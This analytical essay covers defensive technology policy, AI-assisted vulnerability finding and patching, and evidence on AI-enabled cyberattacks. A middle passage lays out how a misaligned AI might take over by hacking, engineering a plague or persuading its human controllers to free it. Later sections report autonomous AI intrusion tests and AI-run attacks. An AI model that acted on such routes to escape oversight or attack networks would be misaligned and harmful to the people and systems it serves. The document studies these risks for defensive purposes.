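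In January 2025, Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and growing recognition of the value of clean indoor air. He doesn't give the size of the grants or any measurements of infections prevented. He is also close to the work, since Balvi volunteers reviewed both essays. His account is therefore weak evidence that the projects succeeded, though it is good evidence of what Balvi chose to fund.

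Start-ups are another route. Entrepreneur First, which helps people found companies, created a programme called def/acc. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, pointed listeners to it when introducing an interview with Buterin. In November 2024, Devcon, an Ethereum conference, held a day of talks on d/acc that covered fields from computer security to longevity, according to the programme for the day's closing panel.

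Buterin thinks part of d/acc's appeal is that it gives developers something profitable to build, while much of the AI safety movement mainly tells them to stop. But profit and decentralisation often conflict. Rivals can copy a vaccine design if a company publishes it, and travellers benefit from cleaner air in a station whether or not they pay for it. Buterin acknowledges that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary, and argues that open ones will often need public or charitable money.

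He has helped design ways to distribute such money. Under quadratic funding, a project with donations c₁, c₂ and so on would ideally receive:

Funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Quadratic funding sets a project's total by adding the square roots of the individual donations and squaring the sum. A central pool pays the difference between this total and the donations. A hundred people giving $1 each produce $10,000 for a project, while one person giving $100 produces only $100. The formula rewards broad support, but it doesn't distinguish defensive projects from offensive ones. When Twitter influencers became some of the highest earners in one funding round, Buterin observed that a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war. He proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many participants hated the idea.

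In Buterin's later proposal, deep funding, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a given outcome, and by how much. AI models extend the jury's answers to thousands of other comparisons. Buterin thinks people are better at such narrow questions than at judging a project's value to humanity. But somebody still has to choose the outcome, and if they choose "better virus research", the system could reward dangerous techniques along with protective ones.

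### Can defence lead in a pandemic?

Pandemics are a good test of d/acc because the attacker may have a large head start. Buterin wrote in 2023 that someone could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory for synthesis and receive the product within five days, though making a working virus from it takes further skill. His goal for defense is to make vaccines widely available within a month of a pandemic's start. Even if defenders reached that goal, the virus would already be spreading before the vaccines were available.

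How much damage the virus does in that month depends on how fast it spreads. Suppose a monitoring system raises the alarm when 100 people are infected, each infected person infects R others, and each round of infection takes five days. There are six rounds in 30 days, so the number of new cases in the last round is:

New cases = 100 × R⁶

| Situation | R | New cases in the last round before the vaccine |
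|---|---|---|
| No other protection | 3 | 72,900 |
| The alarm comes ten days earlier in the outbreak | 3 | 8,100 |
| Clean air halves transmission | 1.5 | about 1,140 |
| Clean air and other measures push R below 1 | 0.9 | about 53 |

In the second row, the vaccine is ready ten days earlier, after four rounds of infection. In this invented example, earlier detection cuts the final figure by a factor of nine, while halving transmission cuts it by a factor of 64. Filters also work without anyone identifying the virus, so people can install them years before an attack. The best argument that defence can lead in biology is that defenders don't have to win a race against a particular pathogen if buildings already slow down most airborne ones.

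Buterin describes a fictional pandemic in 2042 that ends because filters reduce transmission, and then 60 per cent of people wear masks when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. Suppose these precautions make a person half as likely to catch the virus and half as likely to pass it on. If people mix at random, R falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 of its previous value, so the precautions can end the outbreak only if R is already below about 1.8. If R would otherwise be 6, the filters would have to prevent about 70 per cent of transmission, including at home.

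That may be possible, but the hard part is installing and maintaining enough equipment, and an inventor can't do that alone. Filters also do little against a pathogen that spreads mainly through food or water. Buterin reported in 2025 that people were recognising the value of clean air, which is an early step towards having it in most buildings.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA would act earlier, by stopping some attackers from getting the material. But if one supplier in five doesn't screen, attackers can order from that one. Complete coverage probably requires governments to regulate every supplier, and perhaps the makers of DNA synthesis machines too, which means relying on the central authority that d/acc is meant to avoid.

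Vaccines raise a different problem. Nielsen points out that a country can use a vaccine offensively by denying it to others, and an attacker with a vaccine could release a virus with less fear for its own people. The preference for openness makes vaccines much harder to withhold, because many laboratories can manufacture a published design, although poor countries would still need the equipment and staff to do so.

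### If defence comes too late

AI safety researchers told Buterin that there might not be enough time to build protective technology first. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, they argued, the world has to slow dangerous work as well as speed up protective work. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his first essay and proposed two fallbacks.

The first is legal liability. He would hold users liable for harm, along with the companies that develop AI models or offer them as a service. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to cause a catastrophe. This would give a hospital or a laboratory a strong reason to secure its computers, but it could also make the victim of an attack pay for the damage. Courts could reduce this risk by excusing owners who had taken reasonable precautions.

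He would use the second fallback only if he were convinced that liability was too weak. Governments would prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Each industrial AI machine would contain a chip that stopped it unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. The signatures would cover all the machines at once, so nobody could secretly exempt an army's machines.

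Falling costs suggest how long a cut in available computing would delay developers. If the computing needed for a given capability became ten times cheaper every two years, as in Bernardi and colleagues' GPT-3 example, developers could make up for a 90 per cent cut in about two years and a 99 per cent cut in about four. Buterin calls both fallbacks stopgaps, and expects what a supercomputer can do to be possible on a laptop about five years later.

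The pause partly conflicts with decentralisation, because any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's advanced AI by refusing to sign. But they could not use this power to build a superior AI for themselves, and the rule would apply to everyone. Buterin's polls suggest that his followers would prefer such a pause to a monopoly. In all nine, most respondents would rather delay advanced AI by ten years than let a single group have it first. The polls were small and informal, so they are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

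### Threats that defence may not stop

Some attacks may always take fewer resources than the defence against them, but strong protection in one domain can compensate for weakness in another if the attacker has to get through both. For example, good computer security can stop a terrorist who needs to steal a pathogen's design, but it can't help once the terrorist has the pathogen.

A misaligned AI system poses a harder problem, because people may already have given it access to the things they want to protect. Buterin matches three ways an AI might take over with three kinds of defence: cyber defence if it hacks computers, biological defence if it creates a plague, and information defence if it persuades people to trust it or to distrust one another. But an AI that already manages a power grid doesn't need to hack into it. Defences could still limit what the AI does next, for example by keeping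 the grid's controls separate from those of the water supply, but they wouldn't correct its goals.

Persuasion is particularly difficult to defend against. Buterin compares a superintelligent AI under human control to an adult legally enslaved to an eight-year-old, and thinks the adult could talk the child into signing a release. If he is right, Community Notes would be a weak protection against it. He concedes in the same essay that his four kinds of defence do not solve the problem of superintelligence, so he turns to brain-computer interfaces.

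Calling work "defensive" can also encourage the acceleration that worries AI safety researchers. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom favoured getting superintelligence early, partly because it could help people build defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would now count such work as differential technological development, but he finds it at least plausible that using superintelligence for defence will prove essential.

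Technology built for defence can also help attackers. *Trust Everything*, an essay in favour of defensive technology, acknowledges that a new cryptographic protocol could let attackers coordinate without detection. *Beyond Defensive Technology* considers whether engineers could build tools that work only when used for defence. An air filter comes much closer to this ideal than a general-purpose AI model does.

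Open publication has a further risk when countries are rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) mathematically models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the country that is behind does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. Publishing a defensive AI model could help it catch up if the same research also improves weapons. A funder following d/acc would therefore have to consider how much a project helps the country that is behind catch up, as well as how much protection it offers.

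## Does machine learning for cyberdefense get software fixed?

Systemic safety and d/acc both recommend AI tools that protect ordinary software. These tools mainly watch networks for intruders or find flaws in code so that programmers can repair them. Since 2025, researchers and companies have published a lot about finding flaws, including counts of how many were fixed.

### Spotting intruders

The simplest detectors compare network activity with a list of known attacks. An anomaly detector instead learns from past records what normal activity looks like, such as which computers usually exchange data, how much and at what hours. It scores each new event by how unusual it is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. This can catch new kinds of attack. But it also flags unusual but harmless activity, such as an employee working at three in the morning before a deadline, and it can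 miss an intruder who has a stolen password and behaves like the account's owner.

Because attacks are rare, most alarms are false even when the detector is accurate. Take the earlier example of a network with ten million events a day and a detector that wrongly flags one harmless event in 10,000. Suppose 100 of the day's events belong to an attack and the detector catches 90 of them. Staff then get about 1,090 alarms:

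Share of alarms that are real = 90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 111,000. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but usually means missing more attacks.

A language model can help by reading each alarm alongside related records and dismissing alarms that have an innocent explanation. If it correctly dismisses 95 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10 per cent of the real ones, staff see 131 alarms, of which 81 are real. This makes their work much easier, but they never hear about nine real events that the detector caught.

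Published results are often single successes. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reports that one of its Claude models helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. One success chosen by the model's maker doesn't show how many false alarms the bank's staff had to check or how many frauds they missed.

### From a suspicious line of code to a repair

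A flaw passes through several hands before users are safe from it, and models now help at most of the steps.

The first step in fixing a flaw is finding it. Older tools either search code for patterns known to be dangerous, or run a program on huge numbers of strange inputs and watch for crashes, a method called fuzzing. Language models can do more. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026) reports his finding that AI tools detect when a comment describes one behaviour and the code does another. They can also check parts of a program that run only on unusual computers, and point out where the code breaks the published rules for internet protocols.

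Somebody then has to confirm the finding. A model can write a test that triggers the fault, which is good evidence that the fault exists but does not by itself show that it is a security flaw. For example, a program that crashes only when its owner gives it absurd settings has a bug, but an outsider may have no way to cause the crash. Whether a fault is a security flaw depends on what the program is supposed to protect against, which its maintainers (the people who look after the code) usually know best.

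The finder reports a confirmed flaw privately to the maintainers. By convention, the finder then waits 90 days before publishing the details, or until around 45 days after a patch if the maintainers finish one sooner. Models can write these reports too.

A patch has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. Models can draft a patch and run the project's tests, but tests cover only part of what a program does, so a maintainer normally reviews the change before releasing it. Users are protected only after they install the new version.

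### A competition for machines working alone

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether AI systems could find and patch software flaws without human help. Forty-two teams took part, and seven reached the final in August 2025.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the finalists' code and the competition's records. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team, so they know the systems well but aren't neutral. They report that the final lasted about 143 hours and that the systems worked on 53 challenges built from real open-source programs. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Some challenges required searching a whole program, while others covered a recent change to the code. The organisers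 planted 63 flaws and wrote most of them by hand, because published flaws might have been in a model's training data.

The scoring reflected how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that proved a flaw existed earned up to two. Teams could also group all the evidence about one flaw, gaining up to seven points if they did it correctly and losing up to seven if they didn't. Systems lost points for being slow or often wrong.

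Most teams combined fuzzing with language models. For example, a model would write a short program that generated promising inputs, and the fuzzer would try thousands of variations on them. Team Atlanta, which won, ran several independent search methods in parallel and had eight agents for writing patches. Trail of Bits came second using cheaper models, which it gave small, well-defined tasks.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
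|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

These figures come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems patched 80 per cent of the planted flaws they found, so patching this kind of flaw was not much harder than finding it. The totals combine all seven systems, and it is possible that no single system came close to them.

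The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 patches for such flaws. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, all 11 patches were for Java programs. Six of the real flaws were in C, a language in which memory errors are common, and the systems patched none of those. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the systems may succeed less often on real flaws than on planted ones.

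DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. In the slides, a task is any successful submission, including a correct judgement on somebody else's bug report, so this is not the average cost of a fix. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total on computing and models, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 different flaws, planted and real, that they patched. That excludes the cost of building the systems. It is still within the range that companies pay outsiders for reporting a single flaw, which DARPA gives as hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

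The competition didn't require maintainers to accept a patch, which is an important step in getting software fixed. A patch scored if it stopped the inputs known to trigger the flaw and the program still worked. DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software, and tracked how the teams dealt with its maintainers. By the time this round ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

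### Google's two agents

Google has built separate agents for finding software flaws and for fixing them. Big Sleep, which finds them, discovered its first zero-day in real software in late 2024 (HotHardware, *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*). The flaw was in SQLite, a widely used database program. Its developers repaired the flaw before the faulty code reached an official release, so no user had to install a fix.

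CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, writes patches and checks them for side effects before human researchers review them. The company reported contributing 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months. That figure is small and self-reported, but it is more useful than a much larger count of suspected flaws because it counts finished repairs.

### Project Glasswing, by Anthropic's count

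Anthropic began a far larger effort, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. In IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026), Ed Skoudis of the SANS Technology Institute, a security college, hopes the project will "drain the swamp" of flaws in time. Nigel Douglas of the software company Cloudsmith says someone should track how many of the resulting code changes solve problems.

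On 22 May, Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had each found hundreds. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

Anthropic itself also used the model to search over 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 per cent of these to be real, but only 62.4 per cent to be high or critical.

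By then, maintainers had patched only 75 (14 per cent) of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count: the 90-day period had only just begun for many reports, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had more work than they could handle. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, is more suspicious. It describes the small number of flaws that maintainers had patched as odd, and objects that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, because publishing them would endanger users, but secrecy also makes its claims hard to check.

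Anthropic addresses part of this problem with a public ledger. For each flaw, it publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint calculated from its description of the flaw. Nobody can reconstruct the description from the hash. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves what Anthropic wrote down earlier but doesn't prove that the flaw was real or serious.

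Anthropic (2026) also maintains a dashboard with running totals. On 2 November it gave these figures for open-source software:

| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
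| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly, without outside review, so not every report went through the same stages. Only 1,862 went through the firms, although the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings. Some of the other confirmed findings were duplicates or bugs that maintainers were unlikely to fix. But Anthropic also says it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed, so finding people to review candidates is only part of its difficulty.

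### What outsiders could verify

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has counted the entries in the ledger several times. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reports 27 fixed flaws in June, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 202 by September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports 217 in November. Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since the September count, but only 15 more flaws were marked "fixed".

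The November ledger had 7,349 entries. Garrity removed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, which left 5,276 that he treated as validated, unique flaws. The 217 fixes are therefore about 4 per cent of those flaws, and 0.6 per cent of the 37,966 candidates. (Some percentages in the press report are wrong. For example, it gives the 4,866 flaws that maintainers had received but not visibly fixed as 13 per cent of the 5,276, when they are 92 per cent.)

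The 5,276 entries should not all be called "validated", because the dashboard shows that most reports went out without an outside check and may contain false positives. Some entries are probably not flaws, and maintainers can't be expected to fix those, so the share of real flaws fixed is somewhat higher than 4 per cent.

The larger puzzle is why the ledger shows 217 fixes when the dashboard shows 629. Garrity found a similar gap in September, 202 against 421, and concluded that the records don't reconcile. One likely explanation is that Anthropic reveals a flaw's details in the ledger only after its disclosure period ends, so a patched flaw may still be listed only as known to the maintainer. If the dashboard is right, maintainers have patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, but outsiders can't yet confirm the 412 fixes that the ledger doesn't show.

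Many of the reports were also recent. The September ledger listed 2,298 flaws that Anthropic had reported, including those already fixed, so more than half of the November total was reported after that. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws on the September list, maintainers would have fixed only about 27 per cent of that list, so delay explains some of the shortfall but far from all of it.

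Repairs aren't catching up with reports, either. In June, Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cited totals of 1,596 reports and 97 patches from the dashboard. By November, maintainers had received 3,491 more reports and patched 532 more flaws, which is between six and seven new reports for every flaw patched.

Poireault's magazine asked Anthropic about VulnCheck's analysis but had received no reply when the article appeared. Anthropic had already addressed part of the analysis on its dashboard, where it describes patches as a more reliable measure of impact than its own confirmation rate, but a slow one because they take a long time to create.

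### Repairs missing from the ledger

The ledger covers flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source maintainers, but not those that Glasswing's partners find in their own products, so Garrity's count of 217 is a poor measure of the whole project. Adding just Mozilla's 271 fixes would more than double it.

The Firefox figures are also the best evidence that a model can greatly increase the number of flaws that get fixed. *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, in the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, reports that 180 of the 271 flaws were severe, 80 moderate and 11 mild. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws across its Firefox versions in April 2026, compared with a record of 31 the year before. Mozilla presumably also spent extra staff time, and the comparison doesn't separate its effect from the model's, but such a large increase is hard to explain without the model.

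Anthropic reports something similar for Claude Security, a product that companies use to scan their own code. In its first three weeks, customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who hear about a flaw from somebody else. At Mozilla, too, the people who found the flaws worked for the organisation that could fix them and release a new version. These are company figures, and nobody outside has checked how serious the flaws Claude Security's customers patched were, but the explanation fits the rest of the evidence. Models seem to lead to many more repairs where paid staff are available to make them.

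### Forty-five reports for curl

Open-source maintainers have a different experience, and curl's is unusually well documented. The project had used several AI tools before Glasswing, which led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. When someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code in May 2026, the model reported five "confirmed" security flaws. The maintainers accepted one, which was of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

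Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, though he thinks AI tools in general are far better than older code analysers. Later in the year, Anthropic found a high-severity flaw in curl, and he mentions this in Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, as his reason for joining the company's new scanning service. On 5 November the service sent curl 45 reports at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

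| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The change suggested in the last report would have introduced the flaw the report warned about, which shows why a person has to review each patch.

On these figures, 11 per cent of the service's findings were security flaws and 91 per cent were real problems in the code. This helps explain how Anthropic can report that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings are real while maintainers complain about them. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that rate includes duplicates and findings that maintainers decide not to fix. Curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity flaw, so the 11 per cent partly reflects the project's rules.

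Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but much too long, and he thinks they label bugs as security flaws far too often. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. Most of the bugs were theoretical, meaning no user had ever run into them. He may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

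Even so, within two weeks the team had dealt with all but 11 of the 41 real problems. Curl could do this because it has an active team and now discusses minor flaws in public, where volunteers can help. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, reports that over 200 people had contributed code that year, more than in any previous year, many of them with some help from AI. As a result, he spends more of his time reviewing their work. AI has made it easier to contribute a fix, but experienced maintainers still have to decide whether to accept it.

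### Moving the checking to maintainers

Anthropic created OSS Scanner, the service that sent the 45 reports, to cope with its shortage of reviewers. In October 2026, Poireault writes, the company had over 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Projects that join OSS Scanner get the model's findings without a human checking them first.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a test of an early version of the scans. Professional testers examined 97 findings labeled high or critical severity. They judged 85 good enough to report under Anthropic's usual rules, 11 real but already known, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He found them particularly useful when they included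 a working demonstration, because an engineer could verify the problem at once.

OpenSSL's and curl's experiences can both be accurate. The testers looked only at findings rated high in severity, while 44 of curl's 45 reports were rated low. A maintainer who accepted only reports with the top two ratings would probably waste much less time, but those ratings aren't dependable. Garrity found in September that, among ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two categories and the maintainers put 51.3 per cent there.

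Maintainers also lose time reading duplicate reports of the same flaw. Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk. In November its dashboard listed only 3,225, after the company found that many were duplicates and withdrew some others.

Anthropic offers the scanner to teams that already keep up with serious reports and have time for more. Projects can pause the reports at any time, and unreviewed findings carry no 90-day deadline. These limits are sensible, but they exclude projects with no one available to handle reports, which may well have the most unrepaired flaws.

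Holding a finding back also has drawbacks. By September, Garrity had found 18 ledger entries for flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, so those reports were wasted. In other cases, an attacker might find the flaw while it waits in a queue.

Money could pay for some of the missing labour. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. TNW (2026) reports that the fund will support patching, automated scanning and patching that other projects can copy, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. But the fund consists of credits, presumably for using Anthropic's models, so it can produce more draft patches but doesn't pay volunteers to review them.

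Chainguard, a company that sells secured versions of open-source software, says in The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) that its system Athena has collected more than 40,000 findings and drafted over 2,000 patches. It found writing the patches easier than disclosing them responsibly in such numbers. Many of the flaws exist only in old versions that people still run. The maintainers fixed the current version long ago, often without saying that the change mattered for security, and they have no reason to reopen code they have abandoned.

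### Counting safety instead of flaws

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that ML could repair flaws that older tools only detected. Models can now do this often enough to be useful, but people who know the program well still need time to decide whether a report matters and whether a patch is safe. That time is scarcest in widely used open-source projects that few people are paid to maintain.

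The number of security flaws found is a poor measure of safety. A high count could mean that a model is good at finding flaws, that the software has many of them, or that the model labels ordinary bugs as security flaws. The Atlantic Council argues for looking at a project's health and its ability to respond, and warns that efforts based only on finding and disclosing flaws will probably fail.

A more useful figure would be the share of confirmed serious flaws for which users receive a released fix within, say, 90 days. Seriousness should be based on the maintainers' severity ratings. This figure would show whether the repair process works, but a project could score perfectly while thousands of undiscovered flaws remained.

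To estimate how many remain, researchers could borrow a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Two teams search the same program separately, and the overlap between their results indicates how much both have missed:

Estimated total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both

If team A finds 50 flaws, team B finds 40 and 20 flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is 100. Together the teams have found 70, so about 30 are still undiscovered. If two new teams repeated the search with the same effort after a year of repairs and got a much lower estimated total, that would be good evidence that the software had become safer. The method assumes that the searches are independent. Two teams that use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the teams should use different methods.

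Maintainers can also reduce the danger from flaws that nobody has found. In a study of 25 open-source projects, described in TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, Anthropic used Claude to look for code that strangers could reach unnecessarily. One project was OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. Its developers responded with a release that put about 20 per cent of the code out of reach of anyone who hadn't logged in. The amount of code that strangers can reach is easy to measure, and reducing it protects against every flaw in the closed-off code without anyone having to find, rate and report each one.

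## Do attackers gain as much as defenders?

The AI models that helped Mozilla repair hundreds of flaws in Firefox can also help an attacker break into a network. Critics of defensive research expected this, and 2026 produced the first substantial evidence of how much attackers benefit. Some of it comes from tests on simulated networks and the rest from real attacks, though victims have published far less about those.

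### Rising scores on attack tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also ran the British systemic safety grants, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that was 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of this figure's doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. These estimates correspond to growth of about 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above even the faster trend.

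The February estimate is fairly robust, since leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the institute can't say whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 began a new trend, partly because its tasks are now too short. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, but the network was small and nobody was defending it.

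A newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved it. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

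| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These samples are small. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed on 12 attempts in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and there was no security team to respond to alarms. The network had no cloud services or real users, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and larger budgets or human help might improve them.

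Peter Haigh is deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. He said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

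The tests show that attackers with full use of these models would gain a lot. They can't show whether attackers gain more than defenders, because no defender was using the same models to watch the network or respond to the intrusion.

### What attackers have done

Attackers were already using AI before these tests. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, notes in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that in autumn 2025 Anthropic described the first large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. In 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day vulnerability. These cases show that the threat is real but give little indication of how common it is.

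Several governments reported attacks that autumn. The European Commission detected one on 22 October and temporarily shut down several applications. According to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), the attackers reportedly used ARTEX, an open-source program in which a language model tests a network's defences by attacking it, largely without human help. Microsoft has since linked ARTEX to hackers connected with China and North Korea. The program's use in attacks supports the distinction Woodside and Hendrycks made in 2022 between automated penetration testers and clearly defensive tools.

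In November, Canada discovered a breach of its online system for export permits, and an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions forced some services offline. Both governments said the attackers had apparently used AI. Canada did not identify the attackers, say whether they had stolen anything, or link the breach to the European or British attacks, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026).

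Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This comparison suggests a sharp rise but doesn't show how large it was. It would hold even if there had been only six reports in November and five in the previous six months. Publicity may also have made victims more likely to look for signs of AI.

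ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives firmer totals for the year to August 2026. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. The Canadian government likewise said many of the techniques and flaws were well known, and AI helped attackers find and use them faster.

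This fits the forecast in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. It also fits the earlier finding that attackers exploited very few of the flaws found with AI help in the first half of the year. So far, attackers seem to gain mainly by using old methods faster and on more targets. Research that finds new flaws for defenders does little to stop an attacker who has an employee's stolen password, and it probably isn't the main source of attackers' advantage either.

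### How long the lead lasts

Attackers don't need to steal a powerful model if they can soon download one like it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the best closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, run and modify. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

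Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. A long attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model didn't get as far, but someone attacking many poorly protected networks may not need the best model.

The head-start model shows how much difference a lead of four to seven months makes. The table uses the same invented discovery rate of 0.1 a month and shows the chance that attackers exploit a flaw before users install the fix.

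| Time to fix | Found on day one, 4-month lead | Found on day one, 7-month lead | Found after 3 months, 4-month lead | Found after 3 months, 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| 6 months | 18% | 0% | 39% | 18% |
| 12 months | 55% | 39% | 67% | 55% |

The comparisons are more useful than the percentages. Defenders who start at once and finish within three months are safe with either lead. If defenders find the flaw three months later and take a year to fix it, most of the danger remains even with the longer lead.

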